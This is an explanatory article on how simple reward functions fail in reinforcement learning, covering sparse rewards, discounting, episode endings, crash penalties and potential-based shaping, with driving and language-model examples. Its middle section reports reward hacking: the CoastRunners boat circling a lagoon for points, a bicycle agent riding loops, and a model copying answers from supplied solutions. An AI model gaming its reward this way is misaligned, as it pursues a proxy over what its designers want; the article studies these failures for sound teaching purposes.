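# How simple reward functions fail in reinforcement learning: sparse rewards, speed-only rewards, small crash penalties, thrashing, jerk and self-termination

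## What a reward function does, with a driving example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and StarCraft, robots that walk in simulation, and cars that drive through simulated towns. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number, rather than showing the program the correct moves. Training then shifts the program's behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. If crashing brings more reward than avoiding a crash, a learning method can work perfectly and still produce a car that crashes.

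Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside its direct control the environment. For a self-driving car, the environment includes the road, the other traffic, and usually the car's own motor and brakes, since the agent can only send commands to them. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation such as the car's position and speed, and picks an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy but not the reward function, which is why the public policy white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) traces the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning to how designers specify the task at the outset.

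Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Here T is the last step. Braking for a red light gives up a little reward for forward motion now, but may prevent a crash that would end the journey. Only the sum of rewards includes both effects. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the sum of each possible outcome's return multiplied by its probability.

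The standard advice for writing a reward function is to reward the outcome you want, not your ideas about how to achieve it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of chess. An agent rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them but lose the game.

Designers of driving agents often ignore this advice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) surveys 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely. Eight of the ten included shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide learning rather than measure the desired outcome. Shaping rewards built from potential functions provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers discussed this guarantee. Only three of the eight reported the return that their policies earned. The others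 relied on a task metric, a measure of what the designer cares about, such as the share of trips that end safely at the right address. A task metric is useful and should be kept separate from the reward. But when a car collides often and its makers do not report its return, a reader cannot tell whether the learning failed or the reward function made collisions worthwhile.

### A car with a clock and a car with a destination

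In this example, an agent drives a car and acts once every 0.1 s, a common step length in driving simulators. In the race version of the task, the car has 50 s, or 500 steps, on a track too long to finish. A careful driver goes 10 m/s, never crashes, and covers 500 m. A fast driver goes 20 m/s and covers 1,000 m if it doesn't crash, but it crashes with probability q per run. Crashes happen halfway through on average, so a run that ends in a crash covers about 500 m.

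In the delivery version, the car must drive a 1,000 m route, and the episode ends when it arrives or crashes. The trip takes 100 s, or 1,000 steps, at 10 m/s and half that at 20 m/s.

The race lasts a fixed time however far the car goes, while the delivery covers a fixed distance and so takes longer at lower speeds. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every step on which the car is still intact. Any car that survives the race gets a total of 50. On the delivery, a car that survives gets 50 at 20 m/s but 100 at 10 m/s, so the designer has, perhaps without noticing, rewarded driving slowly.

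### Discounting

Most training also makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the usual choice in the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.37, and one 500 steps away by less than 0.01. How long that is in seconds depends on the length of a step. At 0.1 s per step, 100 steps take ten seconds. One of the ten papers used γ = 0.99 with 2 s steps, so 100 steps took more than three minutes. Another used γ = 0.9 with 0.1 s steps, which reduced the penalty for a collision one second ahead to about a third of its full value.

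Discounting can shrink the effect of a crash on the return. If the fast driver in the race receives a reward of 1 for each metre, a crash at 25 seconds halves the undiscounted return, from 1,000 to 500. With γ = 0.99, the return measured from the start line falls only from 199 to 184, because rewards from the second half of the race are heavily discounted.

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they compare returns by hand. For tasks with a natural end, they regard discounting as part of the training method, not the task. The sums for the driving example are also undiscounted unless a discount factor is given.

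### How an episode ends

A crash or an arrival is a termination, which means the episode ends and the car earns nothing afterwards. Training runs also stop at a time limit, which the experimenter sets to send the car back to the start and vary its experience. This is only a cutoff, because the car could have driven on, and the rewards it would have earned still count.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library of training tasks, illustrates the difference between a termination and a cutoff with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the agent loses no reward for being on course to crash just beyond it. If it is a cutoff, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which gives up some reward within the laps that count but is safer near the end.

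The distinction between termination and cutoff affects training through the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. Many methods move the agent's estimate for one state towards r + γv, where r is the reward just received and v is the estimated value of the next state. v is zero after a termination but not after a cutoff. For example, suppose the careful driver on the delivery route, who earns a reward of 1 per metre, is at the 500 m mark when a training limit of 50 s runs out. At γ = 0.99, the remaining 500 m are worth about 99, and so the correct target is also about 99. Code that treats the cutoff as a termination sets the target to 1, the reward for a single 0.1 s step.

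Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues call this a common mistake in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps. When they handled the cutoffs properly, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Some time limits are part of the task, though, such as the 50 s in the race version. Reaching the limit is then a termination like any other, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper a fixed running time and let it see the time remaining, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then dive at the last moment for extra distance. They also built a small traffic task in which a car sits in a slow queue some way short of its exit. At each step it can stay put, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a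 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. An agent that could see the time remaining learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents without this information learned worse behavior, which differed from one training run to the next.

Handling the two kinds of ending separately is now routine, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice for the family of methods it uses. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, lists the treatment of time limits among the choices that affect the final policy, but notes that researchers often leave it undocumented. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten driving papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, so they had to write to the other nine papers'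 authors.

### Adding up two courses of behaviour

It is hard to tell from a reward function's terms which behaviour it rewards most. An easier method is to take two courses of behaviour, one clearly better than the other, add up the reward for each, and check that the better one gets the higher total.

Knox and colleagues did this with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would choose the parked car. One of the reward functions they tested came from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, and 2 if the car ends up wholly in the other lane. (The weights came from trial and error, as they did in all eight papers whose authors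 described their process.) For a route of 1 km and a speed of 60 km/h, the totals are:

- Crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501
- Stay parked: 0
- Arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The crash scores 501 points more than the parked car, and the damage barely affects the total. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate these totals, and seven of those nine reward functions score the crash higher than the parked car. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where ordinary road safety does not apply. The totals depend on assumptions about route length and speed, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would make the parked car score as high as the crash under CARLA's reward.

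Safe arrival still earns the most under the CARLA reward, so a flawless driver trained on it would have no reason to crash. But on these figures, a driver that cannot be sure of arriving does better by setting off than by staying parked, however likely a crash is. Other reward functions do have an indifference point, the crash probability at which setting off stops being worth the risk, and it can be calculated from the same three totals.

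The same kind of calculation works for policies whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose both race drivers receive a reward of 1 per metre, and q, the fast driver's probability of crashing, is 0.4. The careful driver's reward is 500, and the fast driver's expected reward is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800. A designer who would rather have an intact car 500 m down the track than run a 40% risk of a wreck can tell without training a policy that this reward function is wrong.

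If a reward function ranks the worse of two policies higher, it is flawed, though that one comparison doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Ranking the two correctly proves much less, because some policy nobody thought to write down may score higher than both.

### Three kinds of failure

Training can fail even when a reward function gives the right behavior the highest total. Suppose the delivery car gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Arriving scores higher than any alternative, but an agent that begins with random commands will hardly ever drive the full 1,000 m of road. Until it does, every attempt scores 0, and the agent never finds the best policy. Rewards like this, which are the same almost everywhere and change only at rare events, are called sparse rewards.

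If a reward function gives worse driving a higher total than better driving, the policy with the highest total may itself be bad, and better training then only finds the bad behaviour more reliably. Rewarding speed alone can cause this, as the example of the race drivers showed. So can a crash penalty that is too small to outweigh the reward for the extra progress gained by taking a risk. A less obvious case is self-termination, where the car loses reward at every further step and may lose the least by crashing quickly.

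Good and bad driving can also earn the same total reward. Suppose two cars finish the delivery in 100 s. One holds 10 m/s throughout, while the other swings between 8 and 12 m/s and makes its passengers ill. At a reward of 1 per metre, both earn 1,000, so the agent has no incentive to choose the smoother ride. Knox and colleagues use passenger comfort as their example of a term missing from the reward. A car rewarded only for progress may learn high acceleration and high jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Thrashing, the rapid switching between opposed actions such as throttle and brake, can arise for the same reason.

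A single reward function can fail in more than one of these ways, and fixing one failure can cause another. If the crash penalty is too low, the best policy takes risks it should not. A high enough penalty corrects the ranking of policies, but Knox and colleagues describe the objection that an agent still driving badly may learn, correctly, that its own driving is not worth the risk. It then stays parked and never gets the practice it needs to drive well. Rewarding speed can likewise encourage jerk. Jerk from harsh braking doesn't affect the total reward when the braking saves no time, but if the designer adds a reward for speed, the car that brakes latest may get the highest total.

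## Sparse rewards give the agent nothing to learn from

The delivery car that earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise has no loophole to exploit. But until it can drive, every attempt earns 0, whether it covers 3 m or 300 m, so the learning method can't use the reward to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

A sparse reward causes this failure when the agent's current policy reaches the rewarded event so rarely that nearly every attempt in its training budget ends with the same return. A car that already reaches its destination on one trip in five would learn well from the same reward function. Whether a sparse reward is a problem therefore depends as much on the policy at the start of training as on the reward.

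### Equal returns give no direction

The problem is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a large family that includes many of the methods for training language models. The agent makes a batch of K attempts. The method then changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that set the probability of each action, in this direction:

(1/K) × [(G₁ − b) ∇log π₁ + … + (G_K − b) ∇log π_K]

G₁ is the return of attempt 1, and π₁ is the probability that the current policy gives to the actions in that attempt. ∇log π₁ is the change in the parameters that would make those actions more likely. The baseline b is usually the average return of the batch, so attempts with above-average returns become more likely and those with below-average returns become less likely.

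Suppose the delivery car makes eight attempts and arrives on one. The average return is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. If the car never arrives, the average is 0, all eight weights are 0, and the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all eight attempts return 5 or all return −500.

Removing the baseline does not fix the update. With eight returns of 5, the formula would then try to raise the probability of each attempt, with equal weight. But the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The update from any one batch is therefore just noise, which cancels out over many batches.

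Language models run into exactly this. When a model trains on mathematics problems, a checking program typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A solution with a single slip in the last line scores the same as nonsense. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

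The advantage replaces the weight G − b. If every answer in the group is wrong, every numerator is 0 and the problem contributes no signal. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that training then stalls on the hard problems that matter most for improvement. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will get every answer wrong in 92% of groups of eight, and a model that solves it once in 1,000 tries will do so in more than 99%.

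Phan and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation with made-up problems that each required a short series of decisions. On easy problems, the untrained policy already favoured the right choice at each decision. On hard problems, there were four decisions at which it chose between the options with equal probability. After three passes through the training problems with GRPO, accuracy was 99.1% on new easy problems and 0.0% on new hard ones. The two cases used the same method and reward, and differed only in the starting policy's chance of success.

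### How quickly the odds shrink

Researchers often study this with a chain, a row of N states with the goal at the far end. In the harshest version, the agent has two actions in each state. One moves it a place forward and the other sends it back to the start. A policy that picks at random needs N − 1 correct choices in a row, so a run from the start succeeds with probability

p = 2^−(N−1)

For N = 20 that is 1 in 524,288. Most runs fail early, after about two steps on average, so the first success takes roughly a million steps. At 0.1 s per step, that is 29 hours. With 30 states it would take 3.4 years, and with 40 about 3,500 years. Faster computers help very little, since doubling the simulator's speed only lets the agent reach the end of a chain one state longer in the same time.

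The exponential growth depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back, as well as on the length of the chain. If a wrong step takes the agent back one place instead of all the way to the start, random wandering crosses a 60-state chain in about 3,500 steps on average. The delivery car falls somewhere between the two chains, because it can correct a slight drift to the left but can't undo a drive into a ditch.

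### Finding the reward once is not enough

An agent that reaches the goal by chance still has to learn to return to it. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured these two steps separately on DeepSea, a standard exploration test in which only a long sequence of correct two-way choices leads to the reward. The depth of the task is roughly the length of that sequence. Luo compared three learners. A2C is a policy-gradient method that uses each batch of experience only once. DQN stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly. Disco103 is an update rule that a computer search discovered. Each learner had 15 runs of about 12,000 episodes at each depth, and a purely random policy had 100.

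| Depth | Learner | Runs that found the reward | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A2C | 15 of 15 | 0.889 |
| 12 | DQN | 13 of 15 | 0.737 |
| 12 | Disco103 | 11 of 15 | 0.517 |
| 12 | Random | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| 14 | A2C | 12 of 15 | 0 |
| 14 | DQN | 5 of 15 | 0.078 |
| 14 | Disco103 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| 14 | Random | 75 of 100 | 0 |
| 16 | A2C | 5 of 15 | 0 |
| 16 | DQN | 3 of 15 | 0 |
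| 16 | Disco103 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| 16 | Random | 32 of 100 | 0 |

The random policy behaves almost exactly as the chain predicts. If the chance of reaching the reward in one episode is 2^−(N−1) at depth N, the policy should find it at least once in 99.7%, 77% and 31% of 12,000-episode runs at depths 12, 14 and 16. Luo's idealised formula, 2^−N, halves that chance and fits the counts less well.

At depth 14, A2C found the reward in four out of five runs but learned nothing lasting from it, probably because successes were too rare. A random policy should reach the reward only once or twice in 12,000 episodes at that depth. A2C uses each success for one update and then discards it, so it would get one small improvement followed by thousands of episodes without another. A separate set of Luo's runs at the same depth fits this explanation. A2C found the reward in seven of 15 runs and solved the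 task in none of them, while DQN, which can reuse stored successes, found the reward in five runs and solved the task in four. These are small counts from a single-author preprint, and the learners differ in more than their memory, so the explanation is likely but not proven.

The table also shows that DQN and Disco103 found the reward less often than the random policy did at depths 14 and 16. Training before the first success can evidently make an agent less likely to find the reward. In Luo's other runs at depth 16, failed learners finished with average returns slightly below zero, about −0.005 for A2C and −0.00005 for Disco103, which suggests that some moves carried a small penalty. If those moves lead towards the reward, an agent that learns to avoid them becomes less likely to reach it.

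### Charging for every step

One old remedy is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, instead of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The shortest route is still the best policy, but some learners need far less time to find it.

Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge could need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the designer had written the task down. They studied Q-learning, a method that keeps one number for each action in each state. This number estimates the return from taking the action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the method replaces the estimate for the action just taken with

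r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

All estimates start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest one, breaking ties arbitrarily.

When the only reward is +1 at the goal, the first wrong action in the chain earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimates are all 0. The action's new estimate is 0 + γ × 0 = 0, the same as before. Repeating the mistake never lowers its estimate below that of the right action, so the agent keeps choosing at random until it reaches the goal by chance.

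With a reward of −1 per step, the same mistake gets an estimate of −1 + γ × 0 = −1. The untried action still has an estimate of 0, so the agent tries it next time. Every untried action has a higher estimate than every tried one, so the agent works through the possibilities without any instruction to explore. If it circles among familiar states, their estimates keep falling until it leaves.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) gives Koenig and Simmons's bound as O(|A||S|²), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For a chain of 20 states with two actions, |A||S|² is 800. The bound could be a constant multiple of that, but coin tossing needs a million steps on the harsh version of the same chain.

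The bound is close to the best that any learner could guarantee. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a task with n states where every state has actions leading back to all the earlier ones. Any method that has to try an action to find out what it does can need (n³ − n)/6 steps on this task, or 1,330 for n = 20. Q-learning with a step penalty has a worst case of the same order, n³. A learner that also builds a map and uses it to return to unexplored actions never does worse, and on some tasks it reduces the order of steps needed from n³ to n².

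In their longer paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons show that changing the initial values works as well as changing the reward. Either change works by making the initial estimates too optimistic. For example, suppose a designer keeps the +1 at the goal, discounts at 0.95 and starts every estimate at 1. When the agent tries an action that doesn't reach the goal, the estimate for that action falls to 0.95, while the estimates for untried actions stay at 1.

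The remedy has limits. Koenig and Simmons assume that actions have fixed effects and that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. A driving agent never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so it cannot keep such a table and uses a neural network instead. When the network lowers its estimate for one stretch of road, it tends to lower it for similar, unvisited stretches too. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues warn in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control* that optimism can quickly disappear in deep networks if the designer sets it up naively.

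Before the first success, the penalty helps policy-gradient methods even less. If the delivery car wanders until a cutoff after 500 steps, every attempt returns −500, so the method has no basis for preferring some actions over others. If a crash ends the episode, earlier crashes get higher returns, which leads to the problem of self-termination.

### Telling good actions from bad ones

The step penalty has another advantage that remains after the agent has found the goal. Sowerby and colleagues drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world and kept the 5,000 that made the intended policy the best one. Q-learning's speed varied a great deal among them.

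Agents learn faster from some reward functions than others partly because of the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. Value estimates are noisy during training, and if their error is larger than the gap, the agent will often pick the wrong action.

Sowerby and colleagues computed the gaps for a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95, where the two actions move the agent one state left or right. The gap is smallest at the start, 59 steps from the goal, and simple arithmetic reproduces their figures. If the agent wastes one step there, it gets its reward one step later when the reward is +1 at the goal, and it receives one more −1 at the end of the trip when the reward is −1 per step.

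- +1 at the goal: 0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0024
- −1 per step: 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485
- Both together: ≈ 0.0509

The step penalty makes the gap 20 times as large, and adding the goal reward contributes little. In Sowerby and colleagues' Q-learning trials, the penalty and the combination performed similarly, and both beat the goal reward alone. They also lowered the discount factor to see how short-sighted the agent could be before the gap fell below 0.01. The gap stayed above that threshold down to a discount factor of about 0.925 with the penalty and about 0.924 with the combination, but with the goal reward alone it was too small even at 0.95.

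These gaps depend on the comparison's rule that every reward must lie between −1 and 1. Without that rule, a goal reward of 20 would also give a gap of 0.0485. But the larger reward would not help an agent that has never reached the goal, because the agent would never have received it. The argument from untried actions is therefore the stronger reason for the step penalty, at least where it applies.

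Discounting makes the problem much worse on a real route. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on arrival is worth about 0.00004 at the start of a 1,000-step delivery. Without discounting, the reward keeps its full value, but the agent has no reason to hurry because a trip with a thousand wasted steps earns the same reward.

### The case for keeping the reward sparse

Most designers therefore choose a denser reward. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that designers often do this too soon. They defend the minimum-time reward, which is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and the episode ends. They regard it as an extreme form of sparse reward because the reward never changes and attempts differ only in how long they last.

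Their main test was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Reacher-Hard differs from Reacher-Easy in having a smaller target. They trained the same learning method, Soft Actor-Critic, on each of these rewards:

- A guiding reward, equal to minus the distance to the target while the fingertip is outside it and +1 while it is inside.
- A contact reward of +1 inside the target and 0 outside.
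- The minimum-time reward, with the episode ending only when the fingertip reaches the target almost at rest.

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, followed by the contact reward. Minimum-time training was slower and more erratic, but it produced better policies. Over 30 training runs for each reward, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on Reacher-Easy and about twice as fast on Reacher-Hard, and they stayed on it longer. When scored by the guiding reward, they matched the guided policies on Reacher-Easy and beat them on Reacher-Hard.

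Vasan and colleagues see this as evidence that guiding rewards bias the solution towards the designer's idea of a good movement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the contact reward contains no guidance either and its policies also lagged behind. The minimum-time task also differs from the other two in how it ends. It required the arm to stop, whereas the other episodes ran for 1,000 steps whatever the arm did, and agents trained on those often failed to come to rest at the target. The experiment shows that a step penalty with a well-chosen ending can beat a plausible dense reward, but it doesn't separate the effects of the penalty and the ending.

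Success also depended on the untrained policy already reaching the goal reasonably often. Vasan and colleagues counted how many times a random policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps and found that learning went better where the count was higher. Their rule of thumb was ten hits. The training time limit affects the count, because a short limit can cut off attempts that would have succeeded, while a long one can leave the agent stuck in a useless position. They therefore tune the limit, but keep it from changing the task. When time runs out, the arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the step count continues, with extra steps added for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and 20 steps added per reset, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps gets a return of −385.

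Vasan and colleagues then tried the rule on four real robots: two arms, a wheeled robot and a small toy-like robot called Vector. Each had to find a target using a camera. On the Franka arm, a random policy hit the target about 13 times in 20,000 steps with a time limit of 3 or 6 s, but only about eight times with a limit of 30 s. With the chosen limits, the starting policies on the four robots averaged between 11 and 19 hits, and all four robots learned their tasks from scratch. According to the paper's table, the training data came to about 1 to 4.5 hours of robot time. On the two arms, the researchers also trained policies with a guiding reward, and the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than these. No robot was trained from a starting policy with well below ten hits, so these trials are better evidence that the rule can predict success than that it can predict failure.

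The rule is hard to meet on a route as long as the delivery car's. At 10 m/s, the route takes 1,000 steps, so even a perfect driver arrives only 20 times in 20,000 steps. A beginner would have to succeed on half of its trips to arrive ten times. On a 100 m route, a perfect driver would arrive 200 times, and a beginner could meet the rule by succeeding on one trip in 20.

### Help that leaves the task reward alone

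The usual remedy for a sparse reward is to add shaping terms, but these may change which policy is best. Other remedies make success easier to find without changing its definition.

Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose the agent receives its destination as an input, aims for the 1,000 m mark and stops at 140 m. This attempt earns no reward. The method stores the attempt a second time with 140 m as the destination, so it counts as a success under the same reward rule. The agent learns to reach 140 m, then perhaps 300 m, and some of that skill should carry over to the full route.

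The trick needs a task with many possible goals and a way to check whether the agent has reached a substitute one. This check is simple when the goal is a position on a road, but much harder when it is a camera image. According to Vasan and colleagues, the original method therefore has limited use in tasks that rely on vision. Nair and colleagues extended it to images in 2018 for tasks such as reaching and pushing, but their version restricted the camera setup and handled only movement in a flat plane.

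A curriculum starts with an easier version of the task. The car might start 50 m from its destination, then farther away as it improves, so that it always arrives often enough to learn. Vasan and colleagues did something similar with their robot arms, first accepting a rough approach to the target, then tightening the requirement. They present it as a single demonstration, so it shows that the idea can work but doesn't measure how much it helps.

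Demonstrations give the agent examples of success that it hasn't found itself, but an agent trained to copy them also copies their mistakes. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the reference solutions were wrong for three of the eight kinds of hard decision, and a model trained directly on them never scored above 12.8% on hard problems. Showing the model the full solution during every training attempt failed too. The model learned to copy the answer from the solution, and its accuracy dropped to the chance level of 1% when the solution was removed.

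Phan and colleagues' own method gives the model part of the reference solution as a hint. The hint gets a little longer after each pass in which the model fails the problem and a little shorter after each success, until it is no longer needed. The method keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than all of the model's unaided attempts, then trains the model to give that answer to the original problem without the hint. On hard problems in the simulation, this raised accuracy from 0.0% to 99.5%. An average of only 7.4 accepted answers per run was enough, because the same few decisions recurred across many problems. The gain was smaller with a real language model of three billion parameters, whose average score on four sets of mathematics problems was 16.1 before training, 19.7 after GRPO and 26.8 after training with hints.

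Exploration bonuses reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus shrinks as those states become familiar, so the task reward eventually determines the agent's behavior. Lobel and colleagues apply a related idea to agents with neural networks. They use an action's distance from those the agent has tried to estimate whether it remains unexplored, and deliberately keep the value estimates for unexplored actions high.

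Rewarding the agent simply for acting more randomly is a poor substitute. Luo added a term of this kind to Disco103, without tuning it separately for DeepSea, and the greatest depth at which the agent solved the task in most runs fell from 12 to 10. On a chain where one wrong choice undoes all the right ones, extra randomness mainly makes it harder to repeat a success.

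## Dense rewards and how they can change the task

The direct fix for a sparse reward is a dense reward, which varies from step to step. If the delivery car earns 1 for each metre gained along the route, its failed attempts no longer all score 0. Suppose eight attempts cover 50 m on average and the best covers 300 m. The policy-gradient update then gives the best attempt a weight of 250 and an attempt that ended after 3 m a weight of −47. The car therefore starts learning from its first batch of attempts, long before it first reaches its destination.

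Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, consider why practitioners usually prefer this kind of guidance to exploration bonuses. In the worst case, even the best general-purpose exploration method must visit every state at least once, and most real tasks have far too many states for that. But the designer often knows roughly where the goal is. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side. Without guidance, it has to explore nearly the whole maze, but a rough estimate of each state's value lets it ignore the wrong half.

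Rewarding each metre gained is risky because it changes the sum the agent maximises. Gaining metres usually leads to arrival, but the agent may find a way to collect this reward without arriving.

### Rewards collected in circles

Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre gained towards the destination, with no penalty for metres lost. The car can drive 10 m forward, reverse 10 m and repeat. At 10 m/s, each round trip takes 20 steps and earns 10. Driving straight to the destination earns 1,000 and ends the episode. The shuttling car reaches the same total after 2,000 steps and can keep earning more.

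Discounting doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.99, a car 1 m short of its destination gets a reward of 1 for arriving, plus any arrival bonus. If it instead backs away and drives back and forth over the last 10 m forever, its discounted return is about 47. An arrival bonus of 10 or 20 would be too small to make arriving the better option.

The best-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. When Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. On a closed loop, the agent moves as far towards the goal as away from it, so it gains reward overall only if the reward for getting closer exceeds the penalty for moving away.

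OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim and included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

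The game's makers, rather than the researchers, had written the reward. The agent could keep collecting rewards in the lagoon because the targets came back. If each target had given a reward only once, the agent would have had to move on to find more.

A designer can test for loops like these by adding up the guidance reward as the agent goes from a state back to the same state. If the total is positive, the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop until the episode ends. The delivery car's reward passes this test, at least without discounting, if the car is charged 1 for every metre of progress it loses.

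### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer chooses a potential, written Φ (phi), which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus earns something for moving to a more promising state and pays it back when it returns. To see what F adds to the return of a whole episode, write out its discounted sum over the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

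[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later state, which leaves only

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 when the episode terminates, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γ^T shrinks towards 0, and the sum again approaches −Φ(s₀) as long as the potential is bounded. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return without changing their ranking.

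The argument also works from any state along the way. The value of every action in state s changes by −Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The action gap doesn't change either, so potential-based shaping won't widen a gap that was too small for a noisy learner to detect.

Potential-based shaping can give a learner a head start. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner receiving these rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values, and if the guess is bad, the learner has to correct it before it can behave well.

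Ng and colleagues also describe how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals. Suppose an agent must fetch a key to open a door. If it gets a bonus of 0.2 whenever it picks up the key, it can drop the key and pick it up again for another 0.2. If the designer instead gives a potential of 0.2 to every state in which the agent holds the key, dropping the key takes away the reward the agent got for picking it up.

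An added reward that doesn't fit the formula may make a worse policy optimal. It may also be harmless in a particular task, but Ng and colleagues showed that the designer can't be sure of this without knowing more about the environment. The exceptions are changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

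### Ten points a step for standing still

The natural potential for the delivery car is minus the distance to the destination. With 1,000 m to go and γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards for a single step are:

- Stay parked: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10
- Drive 1 m: 0.99 × (−999) + 1,000 = 10.99

A parked car earns 10 per step, or 10,000 over 1,000 steps. A car that drives the route in the same time collects only 5,995, because the reward per step falls as it nears the destination. A designer who adds up the raw rewards would conclude that the shaping has made parking the best policy.

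But the agent maximises the discounted sum. For a car that stays parked forever, this is

10 + 0.99 × 10 + 0.99² × 10 + … = 10 / 0.01 = 1,000

For the car that drives to the destination, the telescoping sum also gives 1,000, since the potential is −1,000 at the start and 0 on arrival. The two cars' returns therefore differ only in the task reward. If the reward for arriving is 1, its discounted value at the start is 0.00004, so arriving still beats parking by the same margin as without shaping.

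That margin is far too small for most learning algorithms to detect. Early in training, the difference between 10.99 and 10 encourages the car to drive forward, but with accurate value estimates, parking and driving would have almost the same value. This weakness comes from the task reward and the discount factor. Raising γ to 0.999 in both the training method and the shaping formula would make arrival worth 0.37 at the start.

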